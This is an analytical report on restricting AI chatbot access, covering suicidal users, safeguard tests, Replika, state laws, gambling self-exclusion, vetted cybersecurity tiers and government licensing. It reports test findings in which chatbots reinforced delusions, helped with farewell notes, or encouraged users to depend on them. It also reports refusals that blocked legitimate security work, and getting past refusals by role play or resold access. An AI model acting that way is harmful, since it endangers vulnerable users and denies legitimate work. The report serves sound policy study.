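No document identifies adults who are in crisis or dependent on a chatbot. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, explains that a person can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation. Past attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide risk, but most AI systems have no record of them. Even specialists are bad at predicting who will die by suicide. The primer quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

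Exclusion could also remove someone's only source of help. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and some avoid crisis lines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis may itself harm them.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Excluding her from ChatGPT would have taken away the only place where she talked about them. But because she could talk there in private, the people who might have helped her didn't find out.

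### How many people show signs of risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% show possible signs of emotional reliance, such as an attachment to ChatGPT that comes at the expense of real relationships or obligations.

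OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week. At the 2025 rates, about 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week, 700,000 signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million signs of emotional reliance. These groups overlap, so the figures can't be added. The rates may have changed since 2025, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly alter figures for such rare conversations. The estimates also leave out anyone who hides their distress.

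### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 100,000 people use a chatbot and 150 of them are at risk, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. A detector catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

caught = 0.90 × 150 = 135

wrongly flagged = 0.01 × 99,850 ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are right = 135 / (135 + 1,000) ≈ 12%.

The detector classifies about 99% of users correctly, but because so few are at risk, seven out of eight flags are wrong. It also misses 15 at-risk people. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

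Whether a 12% chance is enough to act on depends on the action. The threshold used earlier for age checks, C / (B + C), applies here too, where B is the benefit to a person at risk and C is the harm to someone wrongly flagged. If B is 1 and the annoyance of a helpline banner is 0.01, the threshold is about 1%, so the banner is easy to justify. If the harm of a lock-out is 1, the threshold is 50%, which the detector would reach only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.135% of the other users.

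The argument that saving a life is worth far more than anyone's access to a chatbot supports a lock-out only if the lock-out helps the person at risk. If it does help and B is 100, a 1% chance that the user is at risk is enough to justify it. If it takes away their only support and makes the crisis worse, B is negative, and no detector is accurate enough to justify it.

Human reviewers can correct only some of the mistakes. With a billion users, the same detector would produce about 11 million flags a week, and judging them all would take more than 11,000 reviewers if each handled 1,000 a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages.

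### Restrictions that leave the account open

The mildest response is to offer help and let the conversation continue. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier that looks for possible suicidal thoughts, including fictional ones, in conversations with Claude and displays a banner with local helplines. Google's policy for Gemini was stricter in February 2026, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. If a message very probably concerned self-harm, Gemini would show crisis resources and not continue the conversation.

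Saltz and Leibowicz doubt that giving someone a phone number and abruptly ending the conversation is adequate support. Clinicians often help a patient write a safety plan that lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. A helpline referral doesn't replace such a plan.

OpenAI also applies the router described earlier to adults in distress. ChatGPT may refuse the dangerous part of a request and answer the rest cautiously. Since May 2026, it has been able to draw on *safety summaries*, short notes about warning signs in earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless until it is read alongside the person's earlier messages.

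Role play is harder to restrict, because adults have good reasons to write fiction about suicide. But someone in danger can also use an invented situation to get past a refusal. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who did so during a suicidal crisis by claiming to be a student doing research. Ending all role play about suicide would prevent this, but it would also harm novelists and people who find it easier to describe their feelings through a character.

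When people use ChatGPT for hours, OpenAI relies on reminders to take a break. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that safety researchers proposed these reminders after a study of heavy users. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the idea was not pursued until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. Users can ignore the reminders, so they protect people who have lost track of time more than those who feel unable to stop.

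Adults can also choose in advance who should hear about a crisis. With Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began introducing in May 2026, a user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start talking to them. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under an hour. The contact learns that self-harm came up but doesn't see the conversation. The feature can't help people who have nobody to nominate, and someone who has told only a chatbot may not want anyone else to know.

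### What tests of the safeguards found

Newer models generally handle a crisis better than older ones. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their own models in late 2025. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions from several companies. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Measure | Older models | Newer models |
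|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Replies to difficult suicide and self-harm conversations that followed its rules | 77% | 91% |
| OpenAI | Replies to difficult emotional reliance conversations that followed its rules | 50% | 97% |
| Anthropic | Suicide and self-harm scenarios, over several messages, that Claude handled appropriately | 56% | 78% and 86% |
| Transluce | Simulated conversations in which the model reinforced delusions or mania | 69–82% | 2–36% |

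Like OpenAI's scores for minors, these results come mostly from difficult cases. OpenAI's scores also depend on its own definition of a good answer. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide, but the models often treated a person's crisis as a writing task and in a few cases helped with farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), replies increasingly contained both helpful and harmful material. A test that only checks for a helpline would pass such replies.

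Long conversations remain a weakness for chatbots. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave models excerpts from the real conversations of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Every model behaved better than the chatbots in the original conversations, but GPT-5.4 was more likely to encourage delusions when it received more of the earlier conversation. Anthropic also tested its models by having them continue troubled conversations that older versions of Claude had begun. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and an older model 36%.

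OpenAI reported that its May 2026 update improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not give the starting rate. A rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% would both be 50% improvements, but the first would still leave most responses unsafe.

A chatbot's first answer can also be better than its later ones. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined outside help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended such help at the start. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In each of the five pairs of consecutive versions tested, the newer version stopped sooner.

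Repeating a referral isn't necessarily better. The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked once the user had changed the subject. Only 2% of replies urging outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could encourage dependence.

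Nepal and colleagues used the developer versions of the models, without the instructions that a consumer app may add. But Transluce found that, apart from showing helpline banners, the consumer apps were generally no safer than the developer versions. A chatbot's first reply could therefore include the crisis referral that California's law requires, and the chatbot could still handle the rest of the conversation badly.

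Research also suggests that locking someone out of a cautious assistant could be dangerous, because they could easily move to a worse one. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 simulated 20-turn crisis conversations with public chatbots. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, against 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.3, a general assistant, averaged 12.0. The counts include milder faults, such as playing down a risk, and an AI model did the scoring, but the differences between products are large.

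None of these tests shows whether anyone gets better. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see crisis line information while searching online about suicide call the line.

### Replika's users after the 2023 update

Removing a function can also hurt people who depend on it. In February 2023, the month of Italy's order against Replika, the company removed erotic role play without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) analyses 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, or from four posts to 63.

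The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Of these, 34 explicitly described mental health struggles, and 32 attributed such struggles to changes in Replika. The update therefore probably distressed some users, but, as with Character.AI's ban, posts can't show how many.

To test whether users would mind a change less if they could undo it, researchers asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. Those who imagined their companion suddenly becoming cold expected to mourn at a level of 51 out of 100, or 39 if they could return to the old version. The figure was 8 for those who imagined no change and no option to return. These are predictions about an imagined loss, but they support letting users return to the old version.

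A company can offer to restore a function it has removed only if that function wasn't itself the danger. If a companion encourages someone's delusions, the company can hardly offer to bring back the old personality. It could still change the dangerous behaviour while keeping the companion's name, memories and manner, so that the user loses less of what they were attached to.

### Illinois's ban and Utah's conditions

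Two American states have taken opposite approaches to AI therapy. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They can use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but they can't let it conduct therapy with a client or make therapeutic decisions by itself. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

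Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. It also limits how companies can sell users' health information and advertise to them in the chat. A company gains a legal defence if it files a safety policy with the state and meets further requirements, such as involving licensed therapists in the chatbot's development. The maximum fine is $2,500 per violation.

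Illinois bars everyone from AI services offered as therapy, so nobody has to decide who is vulnerable. Supporters can argue that human therapists, unlike chatbots, have a legal duty of care and can lose their licences. But a general chatbot that doesn't claim to provide therapy can still discuss depression with users in Illinois, and Saltz and Leibowicz describe general chatbots as the default AI therapist for many people in crisis.

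The ban may therefore remove specialised products, some of which clinicians helped to design, and leave people with general ones. Utah's conditions could make the specialised products safer, but they also don't cover general chatbots unless those are presented as therapeutic. Someone comparing the two laws would need to know what people in Illinois use instead of the banned products.

### Exclusion that people choose for themselves

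Self-exclusion is already used in gambling. In 2019 Sweden introduced Spelpaus, a national register that lets anyone exclude themselves from all licensed gambling operators for one, three, six or twelve months. Operators check every login against the register. Because people choose to exclude themselves, no software has to infer who is at risk.

*Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) reports a survey of 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year. Of those who had ever excluded themselves, 49% had gambled during the exclusion. Håkansson and Widinghoff found 38% in 2020, but their participants gambled online more often, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

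Håkansson and Komzia report that 82% of those who gambled anyway, or 40 people, went to online casinos. Those figures imply that only about 49 of the 65 answered. Many probably used foreign sites, which don't check the Swedish register. At a Swedish clinic for gambling disorder, foreign operators were by far the most common way to gamble during an exclusion. In this report's terms, that is mainly displacement, because the licensed sites did keep these people out. Some others bought lottery tickets in shops, which the register doesn't cover.

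The 49% probably overstates how often self-exclusion fails. The survey covered only people who had gambled in the past year, so it missed anyone who had excluded themselves and then stopped for good. It included 65 people who gambled during their exclusion and 68 who didn't. If another 67 had stopped altogether, the true share would be 65 out of 200, or about 33%. The survey also counted one bet the same as a month of losses.

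Self-exclusion seems to work less well for the people who need it most. Among people who had excluded themselves, 89% of those who still gambled had at least a moderate gambling problem, compared with 69% of those who did not gamble. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* reports that patients who gambled despite being on the self-exclusion register more often had other psychiatric conditions.

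A similar option for chatbots could let someone block romantic role play for three months, or all use after midnight. A single company could offer this now, but the user could quickly switch to another chatbot. A shared register would prevent that only among participating companies, and it would need a way to recognise the same person on every service. Sweden can require gambling companies to use such a register as a condition of their licence, but no such licence exists for chatbots. Still, a block that half its users keep to could help many people, and it would restrict only those who asked for it.

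### Paternalism, privacy and the lawsuits

Adults may legally read, write and talk about suicide, and many do so because of their work or a bereavement. Restricting them because of a flag that is usually wrong treats them as patients without their consent. Defenders of the safeguards reply that a crisis can impair a person's judgement for a few hours, and that a banner or a more careful answer leaves almost every choice open. This argument supports mild restrictions but not a lock-out. It supports routing less well, because a user who prefers one model may be switched to another at a difficult moment.

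Detection also requires software to examine some of the most private things people write, and employees may read them. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots generally lack protections equivalent to those for American medical records. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries only for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns and leaves transcripts out of the messages to trusted contacts. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. These limits also matter for safety, because people who expect to be reported to the police or hospitalized may stop disclosing their thoughts.

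The lawsuits push companies towards stronger intervention. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that followed conversations with their chatbots. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that both companies deny the allegations. Florida has also sued OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight more states sued the company in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI responded that it has strong protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

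Court cases may give companies a distorted view of the risks. If someone dies after a long conversation with ChatGPT, the family may find the transcript and a court can examine every reply. It is much harder to show that continuing the conversation would have helped someone who died after a chatbot gave them a helpline number and cut them off. A company that mainly wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to end conversations early, even where clinicians would advise continuing.

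## Researchers who ask for help that could also do harm

A tester may have to break into a server to learn whether it is secure. The tester looks for a flaw, writes code to exploit it and sees how far an intruder could get. An attacker does the same things, and the code doesn't show whether the server's owner has given permission. Restrictions on general-purpose AI models therefore also block legitimate security work, as Shao explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

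Biology has the same problem, because research on a dangerous virus could lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic cut off several users whose activity looked close to bioweapons research. Anthropic doesn't know whether they were trying to make a deadly pathogen.

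The threshold used earlier for age checks, C / (B + C), helps explain why everyone starts with the restricted version. Here B is the harm prevented by refusing an attacker, and C is the loss to a researcher who is refused. If B is 1,000 and C is 1, the company should refuse anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attacker. If one in 500 people who make a certain request is an attacker, the chance is 0.2%, so the company should refuse everybody who makes that request, even though it turns away 499 researchers for each attacker.

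Vetting can change this. If it approves 95% of researchers and 10% of attackers, then among those it approves

p = (0.002 × 0.10) / (0.002 × 0.10 + 0.998 × 0.95) ≈ 0.02%,

which is low enough to give them the full capability. If it approved half of the attackers, p would be about 0.105%, just above the threshold, and the company should go on refusing. All these numbers are invented, and B is especially hard to guess. For biology it could be far above 1,000, which would require much stricter vetting.

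### From application to removal

A user who has not been vetted gets a refusal or a weaker model. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5. In computer security, anyone can use the public models to review their own code, but more advanced requests usually fail. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the advanced security requests in an internal OpenAI test, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only vetted users can use, completed 95%.

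Suppose a freelance researcher who finds software flaws for rewards wants more help from Claude. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires her to have a paid plan, show a government photo ID, describe her security work and accept the programme's terms. She may also have to take a live selfie. If she applied on behalf of a company, she would also have to provide its legal name, address and registration number.

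OpenAI's scheme, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak, also checks identity and purpose. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, pay for a plan and own a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. The key makes it harder for a thief to take over a vetted account.

Each company then assigns approved users to a tier.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main limit |
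|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | An individual's access covers only that person |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 users |
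| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, checking fixes | Organisations and individuals | The newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. It has no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each of those applications in depth with the US government. Someone who applies for a high tier and qualifies for a lower one can use the lower one while they wait.

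Approval loosens the safeguards only for security work, and Anthropic still forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier. It also warns that approved users may still be refused help with work their tier allows.

Monitoring continues after approval, because a person's requests can reveal a purpose they concealed in their application. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data, and its staff may review conversations that software has flagged. Retaining the data creates a risk, because conversations about unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief. Some organisations are already exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the data on cloud systems they control.

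Finally, a company can take the access away. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI also removes individuals whose accounts no longer meet its security requirements, even if they have done nothing suspicious.

OpenAI had admitted thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams by May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Access for biologists is much narrower. OpenAI offers it only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, after considering their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic said in August that it would offer vetted biologists trusted access. Its security programme doesn't help biologists, because it leaves the biology safeguards in place.

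### Refusal for all, vetted tiers or chosen partners

A company could also refuse everyone or release a model only to selected partners. Anthropic did the latter with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) quotes a draft announcement in which the company called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that similar models would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond.

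The best choice depends on how much damage one attacker could do. Suppose 10,000 people want a capability, 20 of them are attackers, and refusing a researcher does one unit of harm. Suppose also that vetting works as well as in the earlier example, and that the partner scheme admits 100 researchers and no attackers.

| Design (invented numbers) | Researchers refused | Attackers admitted | Total loss if each attacker does 1,000 of harm | Total loss if each does 10,000 |
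|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 20 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Refusal for everyone | 9,980 | 0 | 9,980 | 9,980 |
| Vetted tiers | 499 | 2 | 2,499 | 20,499 |
| Chosen partners | 9,880 | 0 | 9,880 | 9,880 |

Vetted tiers are clearly best in the first case. In the second, the two attackers who pass the vetting do more damage than all the refusals, so it's better to refuse everyone or admit only partners.

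The table undervalues partners because it counts each as one researcher. A partner that maintains a web browser can repair a flaw for everyone who uses the browser. But a company that picks its own partners is likely to pick large ones it already knows, so a volunteer who maintains obscure but widely used software may have to wait.

Partners can give their customers some of the benefit of a model without giving them access to it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes security companies and consultancies, including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, that use OpenAI's models to help find and fix flaws in their customers' systems.

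In practice, companies have given chosen partners access first. Six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic opened its successor, Mythos 5.1, to applicants in all three tiers, including individuals. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that Glasswing members would move to the top tier without new approval for current models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to a select group of Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks. Shao reports that Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the model's cybersecurity restrictions.

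### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

OpenAI's test result of 1.5% suggests that professionals who do advanced security work get almost no help from the standard model without approval. It doesn't show how often the model refuses ordinary defenders, because the test consisted of advanced requests.

Individual reports give some idea of how refusals affect researchers. In May 2026 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, was stealing login details from programmers' computers, including those for AI coding tools. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, reports that Claude Code refused to help explain how part of the worm worked and pointed to the vetting programme. Malware analysis is now part of Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two days. That may be fine for a planned project but slow for someone whose computer is already infected.

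Biologists face similar refusals. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules for biology with advice from experts, and retrained the classifier so that Fable 5 could answer more questions. The classifier still blocks some low-risk questions as a safety margin, and Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional research or drug development.

Vetting can also wrongly reject people who meet the requirements. A post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, describes an applicant who passed the identity check but still couldn't get access. Support staff said they could not find out why or refer the case to anyone else. Anthropic had approved the applicant immediately, and the applicant was delaying a switch to OpenAI's coding tool because of the refusal. A wrongful refusal can therefore determine which company's tools a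 researcher uses, which is a milder form of displacement.

OpenAI has admitted a larger mistake. After correcting a fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual accounts and apologised. The account owners had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval.

These cases can't show how common wrongful refusals are, since complaints about vetting leave out researchers who never apply, perhaps because they expect to be refused.

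### Who is likely to fail

The entry requirements favour people with an employer, money and a government the AI company trusts. Neither company lets independent researchers apply for the tiers that allow break-in tests or attack code. At OpenAI, vetted individuals get fewer refusals only on older models. On the newest ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, they face the same restrictions as the public, although Shao reports that OpenAI is letting more individual researchers test an earlier Astra model for defensive work.

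Small firms have limited ways to qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier. A testing firm can qualify if it has recently been credited with finding a flaw listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Without that or similar proof, it must be at least a year old and employ at least two testers with professional certificates, so a consultant who works alone can't qualify this way. Every applicant must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use.

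A university can apply as an organisation, but if it hasn't, its students have to apply individually. A student whose institution has no service agreement with OpenAI cannot apply individually to the company's biology scheme. OpenAI's security programme also rejects anyone under 18, including teenagers who are learning to find security flaws.

A paid plan and a security key can be a serious expense for researchers in poorer countries. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, even to strong applicants. Anthropic considers a country's laws and the risk that someone could divert the capability or that a government could force an organisation to hand over access. These concerns are reasonable, but they can exclude careful researchers because of where they live. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police.

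OpenAI doesn't explain a failed check, and its support staff can't reverse one. Withholding the reasons makes it harder for attackers to learn how to pass, but it also leaves honest applicants unsure whether to send a clearer photograph, find an institution or give up. Anthropic publishes a list of the evidence it accepts, which is more helpful, and its applicants can try again after seven days.

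### Resold access and open models

Attackers don't have to apply. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

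It is circumvention to buy resold access to a model that would otherwise refuse the buyer, and displacement to turn to an open model because a company's model refuses to help. Some attackers, though, may use open models simply because they are cheap. The agency's finding doesn't show how many people did either. It also doesn't show that vetting failed, because the resold access may have been to ordinary accounts with all their safeguards on.

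Both companies try to make vetted access hard to resell. They forbid members to share it with customers without separate approval. Anthropic makes organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. It will stop accepting these keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. Limits on the number of users stop an organisation from adding many outsiders unnoticed. None of this stops an approved person who decides to help an attacker, so the companies have to catch that through monitoring. Developers can't vet or monitor the people who run open-weight models.

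The British agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This could mean the safeguards on the strongest models are working, since ordinary defences can handle the abilities attackers have shown. It could equally mean attackers don't need stronger models while so many organisations leave known weaknesses open.

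### How long a lead lasts

Withholding a capability protects people only until attackers can get it elsewhere. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and a few months matter in computer security. Shao reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because the later study may have used more time or computing power. If open-weight models were four months behind on this kind of work, an attacker in November would have had something like the July model.

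Supporters of trusted access reply that even a short lead helps if the right people use it. Fortune reports that Mythos Preview had identified thousands of previously unknown flaws within weeks. By May, OpenAI's security tool had helped repair more than 3,000 serious flaws, according to Quartz. Once defenders repair a flaw, attackers can't use it, even if their models later become good enough to find it.

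Suppose that a new model can find 1,000 flaws and that defenders with access repair 30% of those remaining each month. After m months, the number left is

1,000 × 0.7^m.

Attackers will find 118 flaws if open-weight models catch up after six months, and 343 if they catch up after three. Slow vetting shortens defenders' lead. If they wait two of the six months for approval, 240 flaws remain.

Who has access can matter more than how long the lead lasts. Suppose half of the 1,000 flaws are in software whose maintainers never get the model. After six months, all 500 of those flaws remain, along with about 59 of the others, which is worse than the result of a three-month lead in which every maintainer had access. Rejecting small and independent defenders is therefore dangerous to the public as well as unfair to the defenders.

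The calculation depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. OpenAI writes that a report of a flaw "does not protect an organization" until someone has put a fix in place. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps told CyberScoop that most organisations still struggle to see how an intruder could move from a first foothold to their critical systems. Public bodies may need help from people as much as access to models, and OpenAI has announced a pilot that combines access to Daybreak with training and practical help for state, local and tribal governments and water systems.

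The reply is weaker for biology. Software makers can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can protect people against a new virus that quickly. A few months' lead might be enough to improve screening for suspicious orders of genetic material, but it would seldom be enough to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

The case for refusing researchers becomes much weaker once open-weight models catch up. In the first example, B was 1,000 because a refusal prevented that much harm. If attackers can do most of that harm with an open-weight model and B falls to 100, the threshold rises to about 1%. An attacker rate of one in 500, or 0.2%, is then too low to justify refusing everyone. Companies should therefore review their restrictions as open-weight models improve, so that they don't keep blocking researchers when attackers can use another model.

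American policy may shorten the lead. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that, under its framework, the government asks makers of the most capable closed models to submit them for testing before release, but exempts open-weight models from American companies. The exemption avoids slowing those companies down, but an open-weight model can only be restricted before anyone downloads it, whereas a closed model can still be restricted after release if testers find a problem.

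### Companies and governments as licensors

Trusted access gives a few companies a power that usually belongs to public licensing bodies. A doctor who loses a licence can normally learn the reason and appeal to a court, but a security researcher whom OpenAI rejects gets no explanation and no outside review. OpenAI also sells security products, so it can decide whether its competitors get its best model.

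The companies can reply that they know their models best and would share the blame for an attack. They can also change their rules within days, which a public body would find difficult. And refusing everyone would hurt researchers more than imperfect vetting does.

The US government has also been involved in these decisions since the summer of 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework for the most capable models and expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad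 release.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people who said that the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models early. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. But Ramkumar reports that industry executives think skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

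*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the system de facto licensing and notes that the administration has not published the framework. Outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to researchers abroad, whose governments might test a model or arrange access to it if sharing is allowed.

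Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which points out that a secret list of trusted partners could serve political ends. An administration could give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. The article presents this as a possibility, without evidence that it has happened, and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

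The centre has long criticised President Trump, but others reach a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order in effect made approval before release mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

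The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a law letting the government temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided that the government discloses the restriction and courts can review it. Congress could also have a right to overrule the restriction. Such a law would make a licence easier to challenge, although a court can't easily judge a threat that the government wants to keep secret.

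Licensing the release of open-weight models would also raise a problem in the United States, because publishing a model's parameters might count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers that question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

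## How outsiders can check each measure

Companies that vet researchers, exclude minors or give minors a restricted mode hold most of the evidence on whether these measures work. Outsiders can survey users, track volunteers' devices or open test accounts. Regulators can also demand a company's records.

| Measure | What has to be shown | How outsiders can check | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
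| Exclusion | Few people in the group still use the service | Population surveys and device panels | People hide their use, and families who accept tracking are unusual |
| Restricted mode | The service recognises the group and gives safer answers without refusing ordinary help | Repeated conversations from accounts of the right type, after every model update | New accounts may get different treatment from old ones, and the company may spot the testers |
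| Temporary pause | Access is off, and the fault is gone before access returns | Test accounts during the pause and a published test before it ends | The company may repair only what the test covers |
| Trusted access | The scheme admits legitimate applicants, rejects attackers and catches misuse | Audits of applications, refusals and usage records | The records contain only the misuse that somebody noticed |

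### Why removal counts can't measure exclusion

On 31 March 2026, eSafety published its compliance update on Australia's social media ban. Platforms had reported removing or restricting about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March. Most children who had accounts before the ban still had one.

Shared logins inflate the total, as do the idle and duplicate accounts described earlier. eSafety explains that if one login opens several of a company's services, the company may have to block a child from a service the child has never tried to use. The total can also understate the ban's effect. When eSafety asked parents why their child no longer had an account, 36.3% said the child had closed one and 26.6% said a parent had. A platform's count of the accounts it removed would probably leave out these closures.

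A single company's total is also hard to interpret. Stanciuc reports that in August Meta said it had removed more than 750,000 accounts in Australia. Meta used AI to judge which accounts belonged to under-16s, based on clues such as birthday parties and school grades. The count may therefore include older users' accounts, and it doesn't show how many under-16s Meta missed.

Surveys avoid these problems, but their results depend on who answers. In eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, the commissioner said the number of under-16s with accounts had fallen by 37% by March. That matches eSafety's January survey of 898 parents, in which the share fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. When eSafety surveyed children in March and April, it found a fall of only about 20%. The parents' survey included younger children and took place earlier, which may explain some of the gap. But parents can't report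 accounts they don't know about, so the children's figure is probably more accurate.

Device panels record use without relying on anyone to report it honestly. Stanciuc cites panel data from August showing that teenagers' use of TikTok had fallen by just one percentage point. The data came from Qustodio, which makes parental control software, so the panel leaves out families who don't use such software.

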